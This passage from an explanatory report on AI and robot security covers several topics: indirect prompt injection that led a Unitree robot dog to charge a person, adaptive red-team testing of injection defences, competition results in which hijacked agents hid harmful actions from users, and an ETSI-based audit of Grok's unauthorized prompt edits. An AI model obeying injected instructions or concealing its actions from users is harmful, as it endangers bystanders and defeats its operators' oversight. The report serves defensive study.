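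An attacker can also give the robot's AI new orders through its camera or microphone. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 behave aggressively at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, without changing its firmware or stealing a password. The team used two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. In one experiment, phrases spoken near the robot pushed it towards more aggressive behaviour. In another, a printed code contained an instruction to run up to a person and jump. Both experiments used indirect prompt injection, delivered through sounds and images instead of a calendar invitation.

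BT6 describes three kinds of failure. The robot may move in ways that conflict with its task or safety rules, or take orders from the attacker instead of its operator. It may also ignore or delay the operator's later commands, which is especially dangerous because a person being chased will probably shout at the robot to stop. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

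### What each control stops

Each of these attacks gets past controls that would stop another.

| Control | Takeover over Bluetooth | Backdoored planner | Orders hidden in sights or sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Partly, by blocking altered software | No | No |
| A different key for each robot | Partly, by limiting the damage from one leaked key | No | No |
| Authenticated and authorised commands | Yes, if every route has them | Partly, by keeping strangers from using the trigger | Partly, if the robot can recognise its operator |
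| Plan checking | No, because an intruder can bypass it | Partly | Partly |
| Independent force limit or stop | Limits some injuries | Limits some injuries | Limits some injuries |

Signed firmware would make it harder for an intruder to install altered firmware that survives a restart, but it would not have stopped the first break-in in either Bluetooth attack, because both exploited mistakes in Unitree's genuine software. According to a February 2026 entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, outsiders could alter Unitree's encrypted update packages and its robots would still trust them. Unlike a signature, encryption with a key that attackers can obtain doesn't show who made a package. According to the same entry, nobody had publicly shown how to install an altered package without the owner's knowledge. BT6 has since reported that it could forge messages during the Go2's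 wireless updates, which may be a step toward doing so.

Separate keys would have greatly weakened UniPwn, since one leaked key would have given access to only one robot. They did little against UniBLEed while Unitree's cloud gave out the keys to anyone with an account. Shark's robot vacuums had a related fault, which Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes. Each vacuum identified itself with a digital certificate, but Shark had given the certificates such broad permissions that anyone who took one from a vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. Shark fixed this in its cloud service in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

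Commands are harder to authenticate when a robot takes spoken orders. A robot could recognise its owner's voice, but attackers can imitate voices. It could instead accept risky orders only from a paired phone and treat everything it hears or sees as information. A visitor could still ask it to fetch a glass of water but couldn't make it run at someone.

A plan checker works only if the robot has to obey it, and an intruder with administrator rights can bypass it by sending commands straight to the motors. The checker also relies on an accurate description of the room. Altered road signs can fool a car, and an image that fools a robot's camera may similarly make bleach look like milk.

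Owners can do a little to secure their robots themselves. Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, advises turning off Bluetooth and putting the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network.

### Safety functions that bypass the AI

Factories have long used safety functions to protect people from robots whose control software might fail. A separate circuit limits the robot's speed or force, and a stop button cuts the power without going through the main computer. These functions are also an attractive defense against every attack above. A robot injures people by moving, so if a circuit that no outsider can reach limits its movements, it doesn't matter whether a dangerous command came from a bug, a backdoor or a stranger. On this view, simpler hardware keeps people from being injured, and the security of the AI is secondary, protecting the owner's privacy and the robot's usefulness.

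The argument is strong for crushing and collisions. A light arm that physically can't push hard enough to break a finger still can't do so after any software attack. Engineers can also measure a motor's force, so they don't have to guess whether an AI might be fooled.

Limiting the arm's force protects people much less well if the arm is holding a knife. A blade cuts skin through pressure, which is force divided by area (p = F / A). ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, allows 140 newtons of steady force on a hand, or 140 N/cm² if the force is spread over one square centimetre. A blade edge 2 cm long and 0.05 mm thick has an area of 0.01 cm², so a gentle push of 5 newtons produces 500 N/cm². A force limit low enough to make the knife safe would also prevent it from cutting an apple.

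A stop button doesn't solve this either. At 25 cm per second, a common limit for robots moving slowly near people, the knife reaches a hand 10 cm away in 0.4 seconds. The maker would have to keep hands out of the cutting area with a guard, or use a separate sensor that stops the arm when a hand enters. Both work independently of the AI, but they make it harder for the robot to help someone cook.

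With a walking robot, the stop itself can cause harm. A robot on two legs stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, and it may fall if someone cuts the power. If the centre of mass of a 41 kg robot drops by half a metre, the fall releases

E = mgh = 41 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 200 joules

This is roughly the energy of a 10 kg suitcase dropped from two metres. Pressing the button could be more dangerous for a child standing beside the robot than letting it keep walking.

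A safer stop would lower the robot to the ground before cutting the power. But this requires balancing software, which in a robot like the G1 may run on the movement computer that Laflamme took over. The maker could put a simple lowering routine on a separate controller with no network connection, or build joints that resist movement when the power fails, so that the robot sinks slowly. Either change would add cost and weight.

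The argument also assumes that attackers can't reach the safety function. Spanish researchers found that they could in one version of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could open its control page without a login and send commands, including the emergency stop. Through another flaw, an attacker could cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that INCIBE knew of no fix. A stranger could therefore stop the robot at a bad moment or prevent its operator from stopping it.

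Attackers can reach even dedicated safety equipment. In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used malware known as Triton to tamper with the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers were separate from the main control system, but they were accessible over the plant's network.

The most serious gap in independent safety functions is harm that requires no dangerous movement. In a demonstration for the PROTEA paper, a real robot threw a container of medicine in the bin. Pouring detergent into a coffee machine takes no more force than pouring water. A force limit would allow both, and a bystander might see no reason to press the stop button. A hijacked G1 could also spy on a family or shout abuse while standing still. Independent safety functions make AI security secondary for a weak arm with a soft gripper, but not for a household robot with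 access to knives, medicines and food.

### What European law and the standards require

The EU Machinery Regulation applies only to machines placed on the EU market from 20 January 2027. The directive it replaces contains little about deliberate attacks. Under the new rules, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Makers must identify the software and data critical for safety and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also record evidence of changes to that software. Where the risks call for it, the machine's control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders to create a hazard.

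A maker that relies on collision detection to protect people would struggle to justify letting a stranger switch that detection off over Bluetooth. The regulation also requires that a power failure not create a dangerous situation, so the maker of a humanoid should plan for falls. Makers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, which is one more reason to keep the stop function simple.

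The regulation sets goals and leaves the engineering details to standards. ISO 10218:2025, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one on the robot and one on its installation in a workplace. The 2025 edition added a requirement that makers and installers assess cybersecurity threats that could affect safety and protect against those that could lead to injury. But the standard is for industrial use, so it doesn't cover a humanoid sold to help at home. It also grew out of experience with arms bolted to the floor. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

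IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines four security levels based on the attacker. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills, while level 3 assumes sophisticated means and knowledge of the particular kind of system. Laflamme's three months of research on the G1 seems to fit level 3. But once someone publishes working code, a much less skilled attacker can exploit the same flaw, which makes it a level 2 problem.

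The series also tells designers to divide a system into zones and control the connections between them. Safety equipment must have its own zone, or else the whole zone it shares must meet the requirements for safety equipment. Such separation matters on the G1, where a flawed chatbot upload gave an attacker control of the computer that moves the robot's legs, even though the chatbot doesn't need that access.

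IEC 62443 also requires that access controls not block essential functions, because security measures can themselves interfere with safety. A forgotten password, for example, must not disable an emergency stop. A wired button on the robot's body can work without a login, because only someone standing next to the robot can press it. A wireless stop needs more care, since a stranger could send a false command or jam a real one. The operator's controller can log in beforehand and send a signed signal several times a second, and the robot can stop whenever the signal disappears. Jamming would then trigger the stop, so a two-legged robot would still need a way to lower itself safely.

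## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Google checked its fixes for the calendar attack by running variations of the known attacks, but a researcher found a different way in. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, and a test that leaves out such attackers can make a product look more secure than it is.

### What a test has to specify

Suppose a home assistant reads its owner's email and can operate a gas valve. Before attacking it, the testers write down a threat model. The attacker might be a stranger who can email the owner but can't log in or touch the device.

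The testers also have to decide how much the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With full access, the attacker can inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. At the middle level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the scores the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final reply. The attacker's budget covers the number of attempts, the time and the computing power.

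The next item is the harmful outcome that counts as a successful attack, here the valve opening when the owner didn't ask for it. Testers should check the valve's own log for this, since an assistant can report an action it never took or fail to mention one it did. The last item is the acceptance threshold, which is the number of successful attacks the maker will tolerate. The maker should set it before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to choose one the product already meets.

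The attacker's budget is the most disputed of these choices. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. A maker could object that real attackers would not use that much against a single victim. That is fair for attacks that take fresh work for every victim. But an expert may need to find an attack only once, since anyone can reuse it after publication, as with the flaws in Unitree's robots.

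### Known attacks, automated search and human testers

The cheapest test replays a fixed set of known attacks, so every product faces the same attacks and anyone can repeat the test later. In an automated search, a program proposes an attack, observes the response and revises the attack, often thousands of times. Human red teams, people who try to break the system themselves, are expensive and vary in skill, but they come up with ideas that nobody programmed.

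Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered inputs and outputs, and some used a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence, and against most of the 12 the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two of the prompt-based defences, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95%. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Even against the best filter, attacks succeeded 71% of the time.

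MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the model twice and compares the actions, much as Nassi and colleagues proposed for Gemini. An automated search got past MELON 76% of the time when given no information about it, and 95% of the time when given the full design. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

The researchers also invited more than 500 people to attack the defences. Together, they broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%. Automated attackers have probably improved since 2025, so the gap may have narrowed. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attacks, but the results mean that a maker can't use a good score on a fixed set of attacks as evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

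### The US government's hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found the same pattern in a single model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces. In each scenario, the agent came across planted instructions while doing a legitimate task.

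The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's setup.

The lesson about testing methods still applies, although the model is long out of date. This version of Claude resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so anyone who tested only with those attacks would have reported a large improvement in security.

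### A public competition

Few companies can hire hundreds of skilled attackers, but a competition can attract them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with government institutes and AI developers. In it, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The scenarios included shopping, healthcare, finance and home automation. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

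An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and hid it from the user. In most scenarios, software checked the action and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. The success rates depend on that mark, which the organisers based on earlier competitions and didn't tune on the new data.

Participants broke every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 90% in the study of published defences. Much of the difference comes from how success was measured. Nasr and colleagues let a search run and then checked whether it had found an attack that worked, while the competition divided successes by all attempts, including every failed draft. The competition's rates are much higher when counted by scenario, as participants broke Claude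 Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The success rate in an earlier Gray Swan competition also depends on what is counted. That competition had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an average success rate of 12.7%, probably because it counts sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. That average also combines attacks typed by the user (5.7%) with instructions hidden in outside content (27.1%).

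Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the bound holds only for these participants and the time they had. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, which suggests the participants hadn't run out of ideas.

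Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection's report on its own model. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty, which pays people for attacks on agents in the form companies deploy. This is closer to what users face than a test of the model alone.

### What the latest system cards report

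AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives its results for August 2026, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for October. VentureBeat covers Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) covers the June card for Claude Fable 5.

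| Model | What the testers attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content | 3.77% |
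| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content | 2.87% |

The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol aren't directly comparable because the two companies used different attackers, tasks and definitions of success. The table therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 is seven times as safe. The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 17.8% when the testers moved from coding to tasks on a screen, a bigger gap than any between the companies' figures. The number of attempts and the safeguards matter just as much. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards on Fable. A score for one may therefore not apply to the other.

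Comparisons between models from the same company are safer, although the tests sometimes change. OpenAI's rate for hidden instructions fell by about a quarter between the two Sol models, which is a real improvement if the tests stayed the same. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than its predecessor, but based this partly on a new benchmark, whose scores can't be compared with older published ones.

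A shared external benchmark avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a benchmark run by Gray Swan. But the result depends on which attacks the benchmark contains. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is right, every other benchmark would have given Gemini 4 Carbon a perfect score.

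### What zero successes can mean

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to open the gas valve and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and doesn't affect the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. For an attacker who sends 100 emails at that rate, the chance of at least one success is

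1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

So an assistant can block every attack in the test and still give a persistent attacker a better than even chance of success. If every attempt fails, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and the 200 failed attempts on Opus 4.6 in coding rule out only rates above about 1.5%.

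These formulas treat attempts like tosses of a coin, and real attempts don't behave that way. CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the rate after 25 attempts would be

1 − 0.43^25 > 0.999999

The success rate stopped at 80% because some tasks were easier to attack than others. The result would fit, for example, four tasks where the attack nearly always succeeds within 25 tries and one where it never does. The same thing happened when Opus 4.6 was attacked while operating a computer through its screen. The success rate was 17.8% per attempt, so the coin-toss formula, which gives every attempt the same independent chance, predicts almost 100% by the 200th attempt. The actual rate was 78.6%. The formula overstates the danger when an attacker keeps repeating an attack that the system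 resists.

Attackers can learn something about a defence from each failure, so their hundredth attempt can be much better than their first. A test that doesn't account for this learning understates the danger.

The assumption of random sampling also fails, with worse consequences. The 300 attempts are evidence about the kinds of attack the testers sampled, but an attacker can use other kinds. If one wording in a million opens the valve, a random test of 300 wordings has a 0.03% chance of including it. An attacker who finds or buys that wording will use it every time, raising the success rate from one in a million to nearly 100%.

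Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. The attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attack that works on one copy of an assistant may also work on every other copy on the same day.

### A success rate is not a measure of harm

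Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get the home assistant to send spam and 1,000 to get it to open the gas valve. The spam attack works 40% of the time and the valve attack 0.1% of the time, so the assistant sends 400 spam messages and opens the valve once. The average attack success rate is about 20%. If the maker then halves the success rate of the spam attack, the average falls to about 10%, but the danger to the household from gas is unchanged.

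CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The 57% average doesn't show the large differences between them, and CAISI warns against dismissing the risk of mass data theft just because those attacks rarely worked. The competition had the same limitation, since making an agent hide an urgent email from its user counted as one success, the same as making it plant a backdoor in a program.

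A better estimate multiplies three quantities for each kind of attack and adds up the results:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × average harm per success

If attackers attempted both equally often, there would be 400 spam messages for every open valve, and nearly everyone would consider the valve the bigger problem. But the numbers of attempts won't be equal. In a year, spammers might make a million attempts while ten people try to gas a household, which would mean 400,000 spam messages and a 1% chance of an open valve. A security test can't measure how many attempts there will be, because that depends on who wants to hurt whom. The estimate has to come from the threat analysis, and for rare, malicious acts it will be little better than a guess.

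A maker therefore shouldn't rely on the sum alone. It can set a separate threshold for each outcome and refuse to release a product if even one attack on the valve succeeds. It can also reduce the harm each successful attack does, for example by adding a gas sensor that closes the valve without input from the AI.

### Scoring psychological harm

Testers can't ethically measure psychological harm by having an assistant abuse real people, so they have to judge transcripts.

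The success criteria in existing tests can exclude harm done by what an assistant says to its user. In Gray Swan's competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent concealed the harmful action from the user. An attack that makes an assistant tell its user to die would probably have counted as unsuccessful, because the user hears the message. Tests built around tool use will also miss a false diagnosis read aloud, since the assistant hasn't used any tool improperly.

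One workable approach is to separate what happened from how bad it was. Testers would first define events identifiable in a transcript, such as encouragement of self-harm, a threat, an invented diagnosis or a message falsely attributed to a relative. Raters would then grade each event's severity, considering how long it went on, whether the user could tell something was wrong, and who the user was, since a threat that annoys an adult may terrify a child who hears it from a favourite toy.

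Both steps involve choices that change the result. Liao and colleagues reported how many chatbot conversations contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour, and a cutoff of one or ten would have given different percentages. Using a language model to do the grading is faster but no less subjective. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can fool automated judges as well, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

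Averaging the grades can also hide disagreement between raters. If five raters score an event 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale, the mean is 2.8, which suggests moderate harm. Yet two of them gave it the worst possible score, perhaps because they had treated patients in crisis or been in crisis themselves. Publishing the spread of scores would let readers see this.

The maker shouldn't be the only one to decide, since a lenient scale saves it money. Clinicians know more about which experiences do lasting damage, and people who have lived through stalking, abuse or suicidal crises may recognise dangers that clinicians miss. Neither group has the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Legislators and regulators usually set that limit for physical products, and there is no obvious reason to leave it to companies when the injury is psychological. Until someone sets it,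 a maker can at least publish its scale, who set the scale, and which events would block a release.

### What testing is still good for

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that ordinary software does what it should, but nobody has such a proof for a language model's response to every possible email. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

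The objection is correct, so a test result can't serve as a guarantee. It can still show which of two designs is better, which is often all a maker needs to know. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, and someone choosing between the two for a home assistant should take it into account. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons for the same purpose. They are especially useful because buyers can't infer a model's security from its capability. In the competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

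Rankings depend on which attacks are used. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the competition by a wide margin, but in the rerun it did better than two other models. With a fixed set of attacks, a useless defence can even rank above no defence. Several defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had excellent scores on fixed sets, but the prompt-based ones made no measurable difference to which attacks got through. The argument for ranking therefore works only if the attackers had a chance to adapt to each design.

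Fixed sets are much better at catching regressions, cases where an update brings back an old weakness. The maker keeps every attack that has worked and replays them all before each release. A single success against the gas valve is enough to stop the update. Smaller changes take more effort to detect. A maker needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a success rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level.

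Testing also works better on some designs than on others. If only the language model protects the valve, testers have to guess what a stranger could write in an email, and the possible wordings are endless. If ordinary software refuses every valve command that didn't come from the owner's phone, testers can check a short list of routes to the valve and examine the code that guards each one, though they might still miss a route.

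## The ETSI baseline standard and how auditors check it

ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline standard for AI security, sets requirements for how a company manages its AI system from day to day, and an auditor can check whether the company meets them. These requirements matter because even a thorough test covers the system only as it was on the day of the test, and an employee may later rewrite its instructions or connect it to a new tool.

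### From a British code to a European standard

The standard began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. In a consultation the year before, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to reply, so these figures don't predict how many companies will follow the code. The government submitted the code to ETSI, which issued it as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a full European Standard in December, with nearly identical provisions.

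National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any of their own that conflicted with it. It is still voluntary for companies unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. It is separate from the draft standard for the EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty.

ETSI arranges the 13 principles by phase of the system's life:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff; design for security; analyse threats and manage risks; keep humans responsible |
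| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test |
| Deployment | Inform and support users |
| Maintenance | Supply security updates; monitor behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely |

Most provisions name the party that has to act. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. One company can hold several of these roles. Bondu, which built its toy on models from OpenAI and Google, would probably count as both a developer and an operator. Users have one duty, to protect sensitive data. The standard also has a category for people who may never use the system, such as a child visiting a house with a robot, but only one recommendation mentions them.

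### Requirements and recommendations

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company that ignores a recommendation can still claim to comply. Of the 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. This table shows the provisions that matter most to users.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
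|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Only those the AI needs to function, after a risk assessment | |
| Assets | A full inventory, including how they connect | |
| Recovery | A tested recovery plan | The ability to restore a known good state |
| Model components | Hashes for anyone who receives the components | |
| Public training data | A record of where it came from and how the developer got and used it | The address of each page and the time of collection |
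| Testing | Security tests before release and before deployment | Independent testers |
| Logging | A log of system and user actions | Analysis of the log |
| System prompt | An audit trail that covers prompts | A log of every change |
| Security incidents | A tested incident management plan | Help for users and other affected people |

Many of the recommendations are about detecting failures. The principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain 15 provisions, 11 of which are only recommendations. A company could still comply if it logged everything a home assistant does but never read the log.

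Some requirements are so broad that auditors need considerable judgement to check them. Developers and operators must ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, but nobody knows how to make a system fully resistant to prompt injection. ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after a company applies controls. An auditor therefore has to decide how much resistance is enough. The testing requirement doesn't specify how many attacks to try or require attackers who adapt, so replaying a fixed set of known attacks might satisfy it.

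The rule on permissions is also open to interpretation. Google could reasonably say that Gemini needs access to the boiler because controlling the home is one of its functions. A stricter rule would limit permissions to the current task, so Gemini would not have access to the boiler while reading a calendar.

Other requirements would help users directly. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass this on to users. For example, the maker of an email assistant would have to warn its customers that a stranger's message might redirect the assistant. Operators must also announce model updates in advance, which would help people who rely on a companion chatbot whose character can change suddenly. Companies must publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

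### Auditing the Grok prompt change

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when users asked about baseball salaries or cartoons. CNBC got similar answers using several accounts.

404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An employee made the change, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI then restored the earlier prompt.

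None of these accounts describes an injured user. But the edit affected conversations across the whole service, and someone with the same access to a companion chatbot could make it encourage self-harm.

xAI isn't known to have claimed compliance with the ETSI standard, so an audit of the incident is only an exercise. The auditor would first check whether the system prompt appears in the company's inventory of assets, and then ask for the following evidence:

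1. *The accounts that could edit the live prompt on 14 May, with a reason for each.* The standard requires companies to evaluate their access controls and identify appropriate measures to protect models and data.
2. *Every version of the prompt.* Version control is a requirement, and so is an audit trail that covers prompts. A log of each change is only a recommendation, so a company might argue that a less detailed trail is enough.
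3. *The approval for this change.* There was probably none. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The auditor would ask whether the software had allowed an unreviewed edit or the employee had used some emergency route.
4. *The monitoring records.* These should show when staff first noticed the odd answers, and whether an alert or angry users drew their attention to them.
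5. *The results of the last recovery drill.* xAI had an earlier prompt to go back to, but a drill would show how quickly staff could restore it at three in the morning.
6. *The report on the previous incident.* In February 2025 an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

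The February report could determine the audit's outcome. One employee changed the prompt without approval, and another unapproved change got through three months later, so an auditor would have good grounds to find that the access controls weren't appropriate.

Without that history, a company could comply with the standard and still fail in the same way. No provision requires a second person to approve prompt changes or software to block unapproved ones. A company with a written review rule, a few trusted editors and a complete record of versions would probably pass, even though any of those editors could skip the review. The record would only show afterwards who had done so.

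After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot around the clock. On 7 July, an update to another part of the code reactivated old instructions and altered Grok's behaviour. The update stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that some of the prompt text xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic remarks was missing from the published prompt history, which xAI updated by hand.

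An auditor who relied on the published prompts would have missed those instructions. The evidence has to include both the text that the running model receives and the file that is supposed to contain it. Even that may not be enough, because a company can change a chatbot's answers by retraining the model. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The ETSI recommendation on logging changes is broad enough to cover retraining, since it includes other model configuration that affects how the system works.

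### Whose risk the operator accepts

Under Provision 5.1.3-1.3, operators are to choose controls by weighing factors that include "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Corporate risk tolerance is how much risk a company's management will accept. But if someone tampers with a companion chatbot, the company may lose money while its users suffer the psychological harm.

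Suppose a check on prompt changes would cost the operator €200,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of serious tampering from 2% to 0.5%. If an incident would cost the company €5 million in legal bills and lost customers, the check saves it an average of

0.015 × €5,000,000 = €75,000 a year

The company would be better off without the check. Now suppose the incident would also do €30 million worth of harm to users. The average saving for everyone together is

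0.015 × €35,000,000 = €525,000 a year

So the check is worth more than twice its price, but a company that counts only its own losses won't buy it.

The provision has a sensible basis, since no operator can afford every control and a recipe chatbot doesn't need the same protection as a robot with a knife. Fines and lawsuits can also make a company pay for some of the harm to its users, but they work less well for psychological harm because victims may struggle to prove its cause. The provision doesn't excuse a company from any specific requirement elsewhere in the standard, such as the security test before release.

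The duty to warn users only partly fills the gap. It covers threats the developer can't resolve, but not those the operator could have dealt with and left alone to save money. Operators must also explain the system's limitations and possible failures, but a general explanation may not mention the missing control. Bystanders, such as a child visiting a house with a robot, get no warning. The child hasn't accepted any risk, and the standard doesn't require anyone to accept it on the child's behalf.

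An auditor can check that an operator has defined its risk tolerance and kept to it. The standard sets no upper limit, so a company with a very high tolerance for harm to its users could pass. A better rule would make operators assess injury to users separately from their own losses, and set a limit on such injury that cost alone can't override.

### Audits at fixed intervals

ETSI planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, to explain how to assess a system against EN 304 223. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development, and ETSI doesn't appear to have announced its completion since. Until auditors have such a method, two of them could disagree about whether the same access controls are "appropriate".

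ETSI has done this before for internet-connected consumer devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains that a separate specification gives makers and assessors a common way to check these devices against their ETSI baseline. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says the specification makes test results comparable.

Companies can already get certificates for their management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines they operate by. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the development and use of AI. For either certificate, a certification body usually reviews the company's documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. It returns at least once a year, and the certificate normally lasts three years.

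Neither certificate shows that a product meets EN 304 223, although much of the evidence overlaps. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 must already assess its security risks and control access to its systems. It must also list which of the standard's suggested controls it uses and justify leaving out the others. A hospital choosing an AI supplier would learn more from that list than from the certificate.

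An auditor who visits once a year usually examines a sample. Suppose a company changed its system prompt 200 times in a year, and one change skipped the review. If the auditor picks 25 changes at random, the chance of finding that one is
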